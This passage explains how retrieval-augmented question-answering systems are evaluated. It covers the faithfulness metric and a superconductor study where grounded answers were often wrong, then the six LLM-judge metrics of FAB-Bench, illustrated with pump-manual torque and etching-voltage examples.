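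Most answers about the pump manual are single numbers, so a program that handles units can grade them. A company needs a judge mainly for explanations and procedures, where the evidence that judges grade well is weaker.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness measures whether an answer stays within the retrieved text:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims in the answer that the retrieved text supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

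Suppose the retriever returns only the Revision B table for the question about Revision C. The system replies: "The torque is 150 N·m. This is 50 N·m below the dry value. Tighten the bolts in a cross pattern." The table supports the first two claims but not the third, so faithfulness is 2/3. Without the third claim, faithfulness would be 1, even though 150 N·m is the wrong torque for Revision C.

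In their superconductor study, Iorsh and colleagues call an answer grounded if the retrieved text supports it. Grounded answers were often wrong. With one search method, all 16 of the system's answers were grounded, but only 4 were correct. For a question about the critical temperature of niobium diboride, dense search found the right paper but missed the passage with the correct value, 9.5 kelvin. The model received a fragment containing 39.0 kelvin and gave that as the answer. The figure probably belongs to magnesium diboride, a related compound with a well-known critical temperature of 39 kelvin.

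Refusals also complicate the measure, since an answer without claims has no faithfulness score. With dense search, the system scored 100 per cent for groundedness but answered only 8 of the 100 questions, so the score is hard to interpret without the refusal rate. Faithfulness is most useful for finding unsupported answers, including those that are true.

### Six metrics for semiconductor manufacturing

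In *FAB-Bench*, Qian, Yi and colleagues (2026) try to diagnose errors from grades alone. Their test has 200 questions about making computer chips, based on research papers, patents and industry standards. GPT-4.1 mini grades every answer on six metrics, each supposed to point to a cause of error.

| Metric | What it measures | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the answer covers every required element | Missing evidence or shallow generation |
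| Technical depth | How thorough the analysis is | Weak reasoning by the generator |
| Factuality | Whether the answer agrees with the sources | Invention by the generator |
| Relevance | Whether the answer keeps to the question | Off-topic retrieval or generation |
| Context utilization | Whether the answer uses the retrieved text | Failed retrieval or neglect of the text |
| Support quality | Whether citations are specific and accurate | Unsupported claims by the generator |

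Low scores on completeness, relevance and context utilization can each come from the retriever or the generator, so they don't show which is at fault. The metrics are also strongly correlated, at between 0.90 and 0.99 for every pair across about 33 combinations of model and context size. Qian and colleagues reply that the pattern of scores is still informative when models are compared at the same context size. They have not yet checked the judge's six grades against those of human experts.

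The best example is a question about pulsed atomic layer etching, which removes material from a chip in very thin layers. The correct answer includes a voltage range of 600 to 1,200 volts, but the retrieved text also describes a continuous version of the process, which uses 60 to 100 volts. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the right range. Qwen-Plus answered 50 to 150 volts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 10 to 50 volts.

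Gemini's answer scored 0.90 for context utilization and 0.17 for factuality. Qian and colleagues interpret this as a model confidently citing the wrong part of the text, which would be the same mistake as reading the wrong revision of the pump manual. This explanation is plausible for Qwen-Plus, whose range is close to the one for the continuous process. It fits Gemini less well, because 10 to 50 volts matches neither process, and Qian and colleagues say elsewhere that the model hallucinated the range. The judge may have graded Gemini's use of the text too generously. Searching the retrieved text for "10–50" would help to settle the question without a judge.
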